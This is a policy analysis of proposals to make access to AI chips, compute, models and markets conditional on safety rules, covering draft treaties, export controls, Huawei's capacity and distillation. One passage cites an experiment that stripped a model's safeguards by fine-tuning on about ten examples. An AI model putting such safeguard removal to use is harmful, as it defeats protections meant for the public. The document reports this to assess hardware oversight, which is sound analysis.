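Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, have a different aim in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do it safely, which they think could take decades. Their draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

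The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, the threshold at which Trager and colleagues would start requiring a licence. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Members would have to keep any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Members would also restrict research into more efficient training, because efficiency gains would make the limit less effective.

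To reward membership, officials would normally approve chip sales to members and refuse sales to everyone else. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips located in member countries, although Scher and colleagues note that members could end this access too.

Under this treaty Arvenia could use its 50,000 chips to run existing models, but it could not earn the right to train a frontier model by passing safety tests. That makes membership less valuable than under the other schemes, at least to a country that wants to compete in AI. Scher and colleagues expect governments to join mainly because they come to fear superintelligence, with sanctions for some that hold out. The treaty also goes well beyond refusing to sell chips, since as a last resort a member with credible evidence of a superintelligence project could sabotage or bomb the project's hardware.

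The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council, each with a veto. This avoids leaving China out, but it makes rule by a few powers official. Other countries could join the council's discussions by invitation, and the council could later expand. Surprise inspections need consensus on the council, so either founding power could block an inspection of its own sites. The draft treaty partly compensates by giving both countries all the information that its technical body collects, and by letting each do its own intelligence work.

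The draft is more precise than Belfield about disputes. A country accused of a breach has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware or call for sanctions.

Taiwan, the main chip maker, would be hard to include as an ordinary member because of its political status. It is not a party to the NPT but accepts nuclear inspections through an agreement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the treaty.

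### Certifying chips and services

Two works published in 2026 argue for moving the test away from countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) warns that countries refused access to AI turn to smuggled chips, downloaded models and providers with less oversight, and that regulators then see less of what is going on. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, would sell chips more widely but build the conditions into the hardware.

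Each chip would contain a tamper-resistant module that applied three rules at first:

- It would keep a signed record of any large training run.
- It would tie the most capable models to approved machines, so that nobody could secretly copy them.
- It would check in with an oversight authority at regular intervals, and lose some of its capability if it missed a check.

A supplier would then have less need to judge Arvenia's government, because the same limits would apply wherever the chip went, including China. Older chips would lack the module and remain in use for years.

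The first rule has a more serious gap because it records only large training runs. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards using as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. The rule would miss training this small. Gomes accepts that hardware can be only one layer of protection, alongside testing, legal liability and international oversight.

Catalini and colleagues would open democracies' markets only to certified AI services, and they want to make certification commercially attractive. They argue that a country with strict rules could become a "high-trust zone", where customers can check what AI systems do and know who pays if something goes wrong. Companies selling highly autonomous systems would have to post financial guarantees scaled to the possible harm. Insurers could set a price only if regulators first required standard incident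 reports and auditable records. Even then, private insurers might be unable to cover the worst risks.

Closing a market puts pressure on companies that want to sell there. It has little effect on a military project or a developer that releases its model weights for free. If Arvenia only buys AI services, it has no foreign sales to lose.

The proposals compare as follows.

| Proposal | What must pass | Who checks | What is withheld | Who decides | China |
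|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Countries | The IAIO | Markets for AI products; chips and other inputs | A board of leading AI countries and others | Could join |
| O'Keefe | Countries | An intergovernmental body and other members | Chips, cloud computing, dangerous model weights | Members, with the US and its allies at the core | Left open |
| Belfield | Countries, with checks on firms and data centres | An International AI Agency | Large quantities of advanced chips | Participating countries, chiefly chip suppliers | Probably outside |
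| Scher and colleagues | Countries, training runs and chip clusters | A technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | Chips and chip-making equipment | The US and China, each with a veto | Joint leader |
| Gomes | Individual chips | Regional authorities | Full use of the chip | A multilateral body | Could buy chips with the module |
| Catalini and colleagues | AI services | Regulators and independent auditors | Access to democracies' markets | Democracies | Outside the rule-making group |

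### What poor countries would gain

A threat to withhold chips has little effect on a country that has nowhere to put them. Gomes cites research by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, who found in 2024 that only 39 countries hosted public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offered AI chips. For most of the others, the value of access (*v* in the earlier conditions) is small, while the cost of complying (*c*) includes setting up a regulator from scratch. Such a country might stay out without being hostile to the scheme. It could then become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", which attracts developers by not regulating them.

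Benefit-sharing is meant to change this calculation by making membership more valuable. O'Keefe would offer poorer countries a choice of cheap access to AI models, help with adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for local staff, or cash. The countries that gain most from AI would pay. The recipients would have a leading role in designing the benefits, because some people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's programmes have delivered less than was promised. The offer would also have to compete with Chinese technological aid, which may come with fewer conditions.

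Trager and colleagues would also make membership easier. The IAIO would monitor companies for any government that asked, and the government would only have to impose the penalties. A small country would not need its own technical agency, and the IAIO's results might be more credible in foreign markets than the country's own inspections. Gomes adds pilot projects in health care, farming and schools, which development banks could fund, and would have bodies such as the African Union carry out the checks on chips.

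These offers address the complaint that poor countries would bear costs and get nothing back. They do less to resolve the complaint that a few rich countries write the rules, since a government can receive cheap AI services and still have no vote on the safety standard. The offers also depend on money that may not arrive. O'Keefe points out that arms control bodies have persistently struggled for funding.

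### Benefits that a defector could keep

A country might join, collect its share of the benefits and then break the rules. O'Keefe warns that badly designed sharing would let it leave the agreement with chips and model weights that it could use for the projects the agreement was supposed to prevent.

The earlier condition for staying honest shows how quickly this weakens deterrence. Let *k* be the fraction of the value of access that Arvenia keeps after expulsion. Each period of exclusion then costs it (1 − *k*)*v* − *c*, and it stays honest if

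*pT*[(1 − *k*)*v* − *c*] ≥ *c*.

Suppose access is worth 10 per period, compliance costs 3 per period, and a country caught cheating is excluded for three periods. If Arvenia keeps none of the value of access while excluded, a 14 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it from cheating. If it keeps half the value, the chance must be 50 per cent. If it keeps 60 per cent, inspectors would have to catch it every time, and if it keeps 70 per cent, it loses nothing by being excluded.

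Giving Arvenia more benefits doesn't strengthen its reasons to stay honest if it would keep them after expulsion. Suppose the members add model weights worth 4 per period, which raises the value of access to 14. Arvenia would still have the weights after expulsion, so it would lose 14 − 4 − 3 = 7 per period, the same as before. The weights may still persuade it to join.

Model weights are the hardest thing to take back from a defector, who can copy them for almost nothing, use them indefinitely and publish them for everyone else. Chips in Arvenia's own buildings lose their value over a few years. Access to a model over the internet, or to computers in another member's data centre, ends when the provider closes the account.

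Scher and colleagues apply this reasoning to trade between members. Their draft treaty makes short-lived chips fairly easy for members to buy but restricts sales of chip-making equipment, because a country could join, build a chip industry and then withdraw. The whole Executive Council would have to consent to every sale of such equipment, after an assessment of the risk that the buyer will withdraw.

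The benefits that are easiest to take back are also those that recipients have most reason to distrust. Gomes objects that relying on foreign AI services sends a country's data abroad and leaves it dependent on the provider, however cheap the service becomes. A government that wants AI for its hospitals would reasonably prefer machines that nobody else can switch off, but a supplier worried about defection wants to keep that ability.

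Special chips might allow a compromise. Belfield suggests limiting how fast some chips can exchange data, so that buyers could not easily join them into a cluster for frontier training. Suppliers could sell these to countries they would not trust with ordinary chips. With the regular check-ins that Gomes proposes, Arvenia could keep more powerful chips on its own soil, but they would perform less well if it broke the rules. Arvenia would still worry about losing its hospital computers in an unrelated quarrel with whoever controlled the check-ins. Putting a regional authority in charge would ease that worry, but Arvenia's neighbours might be slower to punish violations.

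## Which AI benefits can be withheld, and for how long?

All the proposals assume that suppliers can deny an outsider something it wants for long enough to change its behaviour. In late 2026, suppliers can mostly do this with the best chips, but models and researchers are much harder to withhold.

### From lithography machines to rented chips

A lithography machine prints circuit patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Only ASML makes machines that print the finest patterns. Chip manufacturers, above all TSMC, use them to make the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A packaging plant then mounts the die beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a fast die sits idle if data reaches it too slowly. Nearly all HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Nvidia designs most of the finished chips, and cloud companies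 buy many of them to rent out.

Refusing to provide cloud computing hurts the same day, while refusing to sell chips hurts over a few years. Refusing to sell lithography machines takes even longer to have an effect, but a country that has to develop its own may need more than a decade.

Rented computing is also concentrated. Gomes cites figures showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15 per cent. But Heim and colleagues list Alibaba and Tencent among the largest cloud companies, so an Arvenian developer refused by Amazon could ask a Chinese company instead.

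### What Huawei can make

The main alternative to Nvidia is Huawei, a Chinese electronics company. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its best, the Ascend 950DT, does about half the arithmetic of an H100, a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

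Memory is the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. The rest rely on smuggled HBM or on foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled before American controls took effect in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out this year. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also supports the view that memory is the main limit, because it finds that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has more than enough capacity to make the logic dies.

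By these figures, Arvenia's outside option is weak. Matching the peak arithmetic of 50,000 Nvidia B300 chips would take about 340,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, and Huawei will make only about 320,000 of the better version of that chip in 2026. Huawei also has customers in China to supply. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the company was exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, but *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) noted that Huawei had admitted supply cannot keep up with demand.

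Arvenia would do better if it only wanted to run existing models. Running a model often depends more on how fast memory can supply data than on how fast the chip does arithmetic. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for the 950DT and $40,000 for the B300, the two chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Refusing to sell chips therefore hurts a country that wants to train frontier models more than one that only wants to run existing models, for example in a chatbot for its tax office.

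Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chips will stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM, its output in 2028 would be around 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly 1 per cent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it could produce 12 to 18 million in 2030. Epoch AI stresses that this is small compared with Nvidia's likely output, but it is also between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will ship in 2026, enough to fill many orders like Arvenia's. The relative gap may reassure a supplier that wants to stay ahead of China, but the absolute quantity matters more for a safety scheme, because a model that can help someone make a pandemic virus is no less dangerous when a rival has a better one.

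By the earlier conditions, as substitutes improve, a member has reason to cheat before it has reason to leave, and the interval could last years. Suppose access is worth 10 a year to Arvenia and this value falls by 1 each year as Huawei's chips improve. Compliance costs 3, inspectors detect half of all cheating, and a cheat loses access for three years. Arvenia then stays honest only while access is worth at least 5, which is true for five years. It still gains from membership until the seventh year, so for the last two years it would have good reason to remain a member and cheat.

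### The chips that Beijing turned away

In 2025 the Trump administration began letting Nvidia sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the United States had approved sales to ten Chinese firms. But in November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the stored chips had roughly two-thirds of the computing power of Huawei's output for the year.

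Beijing did let some H200 chips in. In July, The Straits Times reported in *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) that firms could apply if they stated how many chips they wanted and why, and that the total might stay below 200,000. In August, ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, but James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that most of these had to stay outside the mainland. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* thought Beijing wanted to ease a temporary shortage of training chips while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

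The companies themselves wanted more chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost over 6 million yuan on China's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list price, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia may fill only 5 to 10 per cent of those orders.

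The American offer did not depend on how China regulated AI, so Beijing was not rejecting a safety bargain. But its behaviour still shows a problem for such a bargain. Access can be worth much more to companies than to their government, which also considers the risk of depending on a rival. A government that accepts American chips today gives the United States more power to threaten it later, and the more effective that threat would be, the more reason a wary government has to avoid buying the chips at all.

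Unlike China, Arvenia has no chip industry to protect and would depend on others for chips whatever it did. Beijing's refusal is therefore better evidence about the few countries that could build their own chips than about the many that could not.

### Did the controls slow China down?

Nobody can observe what Chinese AI would look like if the United States had not restricted chip sales in October 2022. The evidence about hardware is the clearest. Chinese companies are short of computing power and pay heavily for American chips when they can get them. Epoch AI reports that when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Another Epoch AI analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, attributes the difficulties to both the controls on chipmaking equipment,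 which raise the cost of manufacturing, and poor software for Chinese chips. Export controls explain only the manufacturing problem.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the controls work and should stay. It calculates that until 2028 or 2029, China could not make as much computing power in a year as three million H200s would provide. That fits Epoch AI's figures. The paper also claims that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would still make less than half as much as Nvidia. That looks too strong, because a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100-equivalents, close to what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

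The effect on China's models is harder to find. According to CNAS's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), DeepSeek released R1 a little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Gomes fairly takes R1 as proof that export controls alone cannot prevent highly capable models, but R1 was a weak test of the controls because DeepSeek had used Nvidia H800s. Nvidia designed these chips to comply with the 2022 rule and could legally sell them to China for about a year.

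Judging by a rough calculation, Chinese developers have found ways around much of the shortage. CNAS, also an American think tank, cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability halves every eight months. If Chinese developers had 25 times less computing power than American ones and could only wait for methods to improve, they would trail by about three years. The best Chinese models actually trail by months. Part of the reason is that Chinese developers have more computing power than Huawei supplies, because they own Nvidia chips and rent machines abroad as well. They are also good researchers and learn from American models.

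The controls also appear to have sped up China's self-reliance. Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* names export controls as one cause of the change in China's market. The research firm Bernstein projects that Chinese suppliers' share of the country's AI chips will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, according to the news site Forkast, which also says that domestic capacity will exceed demand by 2028.

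The forecast of a surplus is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's account of the memory shortage. The rising domestic share is easier to believe, but it is weak evidence of higher output, because the share also rises when a country imports fewer chips and its own factories make no more than before. China also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, and CNAS estimates that close to $100 billion has been invested through it.

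The two kinds of American control probably had opposite effects on China's outside option. Refusing to sell finished chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, and those customers help it find faults and improve its software. Refusing to sell lithography machines and HBM made it harder for Huawei to supply them. Together, the controls appear to have denied China a lot of computing power and made it more determined to do without American suppliers, while giving the United States a much smaller lead in models than in computing power. Beijing's limits on the H200 suggest that this determination persists even after the United States relaxes its controls.

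That supports the choice in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to restrict chip-making equipment more tightly than chips. CNAS also favours selling computing power, but its reason is that restricting friendly countries too much encourages them to look for other suppliers. It wants the United States to supply partners generously with computing power below the frontier.

### Models that anyone can download

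The strongest public models in late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which keep their weights secret and can cut off a customer at any time. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail these by some months, though the gap depends on the task and the models compared. In December 2026 Amazon released Ergo, an American open-weight model. The Rundown AI (2026) reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* that Ergo passed 65 per cent of the tasks in Amazon's coding test, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent at ten times the cost. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, beat Ergo on two coding tests.

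If open-weight models and the withheld models keep improving at the same rate, a country that can use only open-weight models will stay about the same number of months behind for as long as the refusal lasts. That gap might hardly affect Arvenia's hospitals, but it might matter a great deal to its cyber-defence agency, because attackers abroad could use a better model than the agency had to find flaws in Arvenian software.

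Open-weight models have also become easier to run. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's main model in late 2022, fell more than 280-fold in two years. Small versions now run on ordinary servers, so a country can use them without advanced chips. Gomes points out that running someone else's model does not give a country the ability to train one. It must wait for a foreign company to publish the next version, and that company may decide to stop publishing, though no American supplier controls that decision.

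### Learning from a closed model's answers

Distillation lets a developer get some of a closed model's ability without stealing its weights. The developer sends the model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves much of the cost of working out what good answers look like. Companies often use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models.

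Withholding a model is difficult because every customer who can ask it questions can also collect its answers as training data. A company could refuse to serve Arvenia but still sell to a firm in another country that passes the answers on. The company can limit how much each customer uses the model, look for suspicious patterns and hide the model's reasoning, but strict limits also annoy honest customers.

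CNAS reported that DeepSeek was widely believed to have drawn on OpenAI's knowledge to build R1, through distillation or perhaps through conversations at Silicon Valley parties. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

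In talks that July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters (2026) reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distillation is not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service. An American official told Reuters that Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

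If the American official is right, cutting off access to closed models would widen the gap considerably, because the followers could no longer train on those models' answers; if the others are right, the effect would be smaller. None of these people was neutral. Training the same Chinese model with and without the American answers would settle the question, but nobody has published such an experiment. In either case, a supplier would have to cut off anyone willing to resell answers, so a refusal aimed at one country could restrict customers in many others.

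### Researchers and engineers

Governments can refuse visas and restrict what their citizens do abroad, but they cannot stop a researcher from thinking about AI. The strongest restriction so far came in October 2022, when the US Commerce Department required American citizens, permanent residents and anyone else in the United States to get a licence before helping to develop or make advanced chips at plants in China. Within days, ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

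The rule had a quick effect because chipmaking machines need frequent attention from people who know them well, and a plant cannot train replacements in a few weeks. But it covered only people with a connection to the United States, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer could do the same work unless their own government objected. It also did not cover AI research, so an American who knew how to train a frontier model could take that knowledge to many places.

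Restrictions on AI researchers would have come late in any case. The *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, by the American research group MacroPolo, covers researchers with papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth, the share working in the United States fell from 59 per cent in 2019 to 42 per cent in 2022. The share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent, and 47 per cent had taken their first degree there. Conference papers are an imperfect measure because companies keep some of their best work secret. But *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) found the same pattern at DeepSeek, where more than half of the researchers it traced had never studied or worked outside China.

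Visa restrictions can therefore help the country they are supposed to hold back. Unlike a chip that the supplier keeps, a researcher who is refused a visa can work for someone else. In 2020 the United States barred some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to institutions that support China's military. In September 2025 it announced a $100,000 fee for new petitions for the H-1B, its main visa for skilled workers. China opened a new visa for young scientists and engineers the following month.

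Tying visas to a country's safety rules would also penalise students for laws they don't control. Some of those refused visas might go home and make their country less dependent on foreigners. Offering training places to countries that comply seems more useful, although nobody can take the training back if a country later breaks the rules.

### Customers abroad

A government can also deny foreign developers access to its customers. The pressure this puts on a developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from that market. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported that 49 per cent of its 2024 revenue came from the United States, 29 per cent from Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 16 per cent from Asia and the Pacific, and 6 per cent from the rest of the Americas. Microsoft made 51 per cent of its revenue in the United States in the year to June 2025. These figures include advertising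 and office software, so they are only a rough guide to what each company would lose if a region closed its market to AI.

Some Chinese developers depend even more on foreign customers. MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video models, said before its Hong Kong listing that more than 70 per cent of its revenue came from outside mainland China. Losing access to foreign markets would hurt it much more than it would hurt a developer that sells mainly to Chinese companies and ministries.

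Market access keeps its value much better than a chip does. Banks and large companies usually obey an order to stop buying a service, though individuals can sometimes get around it. A developer shut out of one market can look for customers in another, but no market comparable to Europe will emerge within a few years.

Closing a market also hurts the country that closes it, because its own people lose the service. Good open-weight models strengthen a European threat to shut out an American developer, since Europeans would have something else to use, though they also weaken an American threat to withhold models from Arvenia. Similarly, Beijing could limit purchases from Nvidia partly because Huawei was an alternative supplier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, according to Forkast.

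### Ranking the four

The ranking below is for a country like Arvenia, which wants to develop AI but cannot make the chips.

| Rank | Benefit | Who can withhold it | Main substitutes | How long a refusal is likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compute | A few chip-making countries and cloud companies | Huawei's chips, older chips, rented machines | Until about 2030 for frontier training; less for running models |
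| 2 | Markets | Governments of large economies | Customers elsewhere | As long as the market stays large, but only for developers that export |
| 3 | Models | Developers of closed models | Open-weight models, distillation | For as long as it lasts, but it leaves the outsider only some months behind |
| 4 | Talent | Governments, through visas and rules for their citizens | Home-trained staff, recruits from other countries | Possibly years for chip engineers; very little for AI research in China |

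Compute comes first because it has few suppliers, nobody can copy it, and buyers must keep buying more. Markets would come first for a country that makes its own chips and sells AI abroad, as China increasingly does, but they rank lower here because Arvenia has little to sell yet. Models rank above talent because a company can restore an account as quickly as it closed it, so a country that corrects a breach regains access at once, while a researcher who has gone home and started a company may not want to come back.

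## What do today's rules on access to AI require in return?

Under American rules, access to advanced chips depends mainly on keeping them away from Chinese companies and the Chinese military. None of the chip rules in force in December 2026 requires a buyer to test its models for dangerous capabilities, so Arvenia could pass the strictest AI law in the world without improving its chances of getting 50,000 chips. The European Union does impose safety duties on companies that sell the most powerful models there, and some AI companies vet customers for their strongest systems.

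### Three groups of countries

The United States came closest to a worldwide scheme in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule. It sorted countries into three tiers. Close partners such as Japan, Taiwan and Germany could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the world was in the middle tier and could buy chips only up to a cap.

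The bureau set the cap in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. A country in the middle tier could receive 790 million TPP in total by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Arvenia's single order would have used up its whole allowance.

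Companies could get around the cap by becoming validated end users. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened this status to data centres the previous October. An approved operator no longer needed a licence for each shipment, and in return it accepted security standards, regular reporting and visits from American officials. The Diffusion Rule created two versions:

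- A "universal" validated end user had to have its headquarters in the United States or a close partner. It could build in most countries, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced computing power in the top tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.
- A "national" validated end user could come from the middle tier. It could install up to about 320,000 H100s in a given country by the end of 2027.

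A middle-tier government could also double its country's cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls and technology security with American policy. Arvenia could therefore have chosen between proving that its data centres were secure and aligning its policies more closely with Washington's.

According to JD Supra, a legal news service, even some buyers in the top tier had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the favoured countries or rent them to anyone outside those countries. For shipments above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the bureau had to receive the certificate before the first chip shipped.

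The rule came closest to addressing safety in its treatment of model weights. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if it was trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, while open-weight models were exempt. A large training run is a rough sign that a model may be dangerous, but exporters had to show that the weights would be secure and in trusted hands, not that the model was safe. A developer could keep selling access to a model that failed every safety test.

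The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, just before most of its requirements were due to apply. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from industry and from American partners and allies. The bureau formally repealed most of the rule only in November 2026, and removed the export classification for model weights with it. The rule had set out its conditions in advance, which buyers need if they are to invest in meeting them. But a company that started doing so in January 2025 would have learned four months later that it would not get the status it wanted. Buyers will also need to believe that any future scheme will stay in force after an election.

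### Chips for the Gulf

The administration then negotiated with buyers one at a time. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The Emirates promised to bring their national security rules closer to American ones, to guard against diversion, and to invest in data centres in the United States.

The first large approvals for Gulf companies came that November. The Commerce Department authorised the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42, an Emirati AI company, and the same number to Humain, its Saudi counterpart. Both had to meet what the department called rigorous security and reporting requirements, but it did not publish the details. G42 had already made a larger political concession in 2023, when it began removing Chinese equipment from its data centres to reassure American officials.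 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024.

The Gulf terms combined security, non-diversion, political alignment and a good deal of money. The announced terms did not include safety testing of the models that G42 and Humain would train. Negotiating privately lets a supplier fit the terms to the buyer, and G42's break with Chinese suppliers shows that the offer of chips can bring about a real change in conduct. But a third country can't read the terms and try to meet them. Arvenia, which has no sovereign wealth fund, might reasonably conclude that access required an investment it could not afford.

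### Approved, not shipped

The conditions for China are public and detailed. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed it would refuse any application to sell chips like the H200 there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this presumption with a case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and under a limit on memory speed. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it qualifies for this review, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do not.

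Several of the conditions protect American buyers. An exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any order from customers in the United States or take factory capacity away from chips meant for them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to American customers. A separate 25 per cent tariff gives the US government a share of the proceeds.

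Other conditions concern who uses the chips. The Chinese customer must screen its own clients, secure its buildings and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The exporter must list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea. The sale must also comply with the separate rules against military use.

The rule also requires independent testing before shipment. A laboratory headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the sale, must test the chips there, or a sample from each batch, to check that they are no more powerful than the exporter claimed. Advocates of conditional access want much the same kind of third-party verification, but this testing covers only the hardware, not how people use it.

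The results became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a legal power to release licensing records. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The bureau had approved 879,868 of them, or about 26 per cent, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

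These are approvals, not deliveries. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries, which run from December 2025 to May 2026, carry the label "Approved, not shipped". Some chips arrived later, including the small consignments that ByteDance and Tencent received in August. Beijing's own import limits probably explain much of the gap.

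The approvals also show how loosely the bureau applied the political condition. They covered 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, though Inquisitr reports that some of the approved buyers were added to it only after getting their licences. Mast's committee also objected that Nvidia had proposed to sell through firms that might be fronts for smugglers.

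### Seven hundred and sixty chips

Until recently, a Chinese company that was refused a licence for AI chips could legally rent the same chips remotely from a data centre in another country, such as Malaysia. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

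A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent company is based there. According to Morrison Foerster, "significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, whether in a single data centre or in several that are linked and work as one.

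In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or roughly 760. Newer chips reach it sooner. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so some 330 of them are enough.

That is a small number for frontier AI. At 40 per cent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers, a fairly typical rate for training, 758 H100s would take about 13 months to perform 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. A Chinese company that stays below the threshold can still run a chatbot or adapt an existing model, but it can't train a frontier model at one site in any useful time. This matches the rule's stated purpose, which is to stop companies from countries of concern using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

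If Arvenia rented 760 of its 50,000 chips (about 1.5 per cent) to a Chinese company, its supplier would need a licence for chips going to the data centre that houses them. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips arrive and the chips then change hands or use. Operators already above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". But if an Arvenian developer used the other 49,240 chips to train a frontier model without testing it, the supplier would not need a licence for that reason.

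The bureau also began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Its stated reason was diversion, and Johnson reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, found a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there would end up elsewhere. The rule also restored older licence requirements for several other groups of countries, including the Gulf states and Vietnam. Countries outside all these groups generally need no licence for chips they will use themselves.

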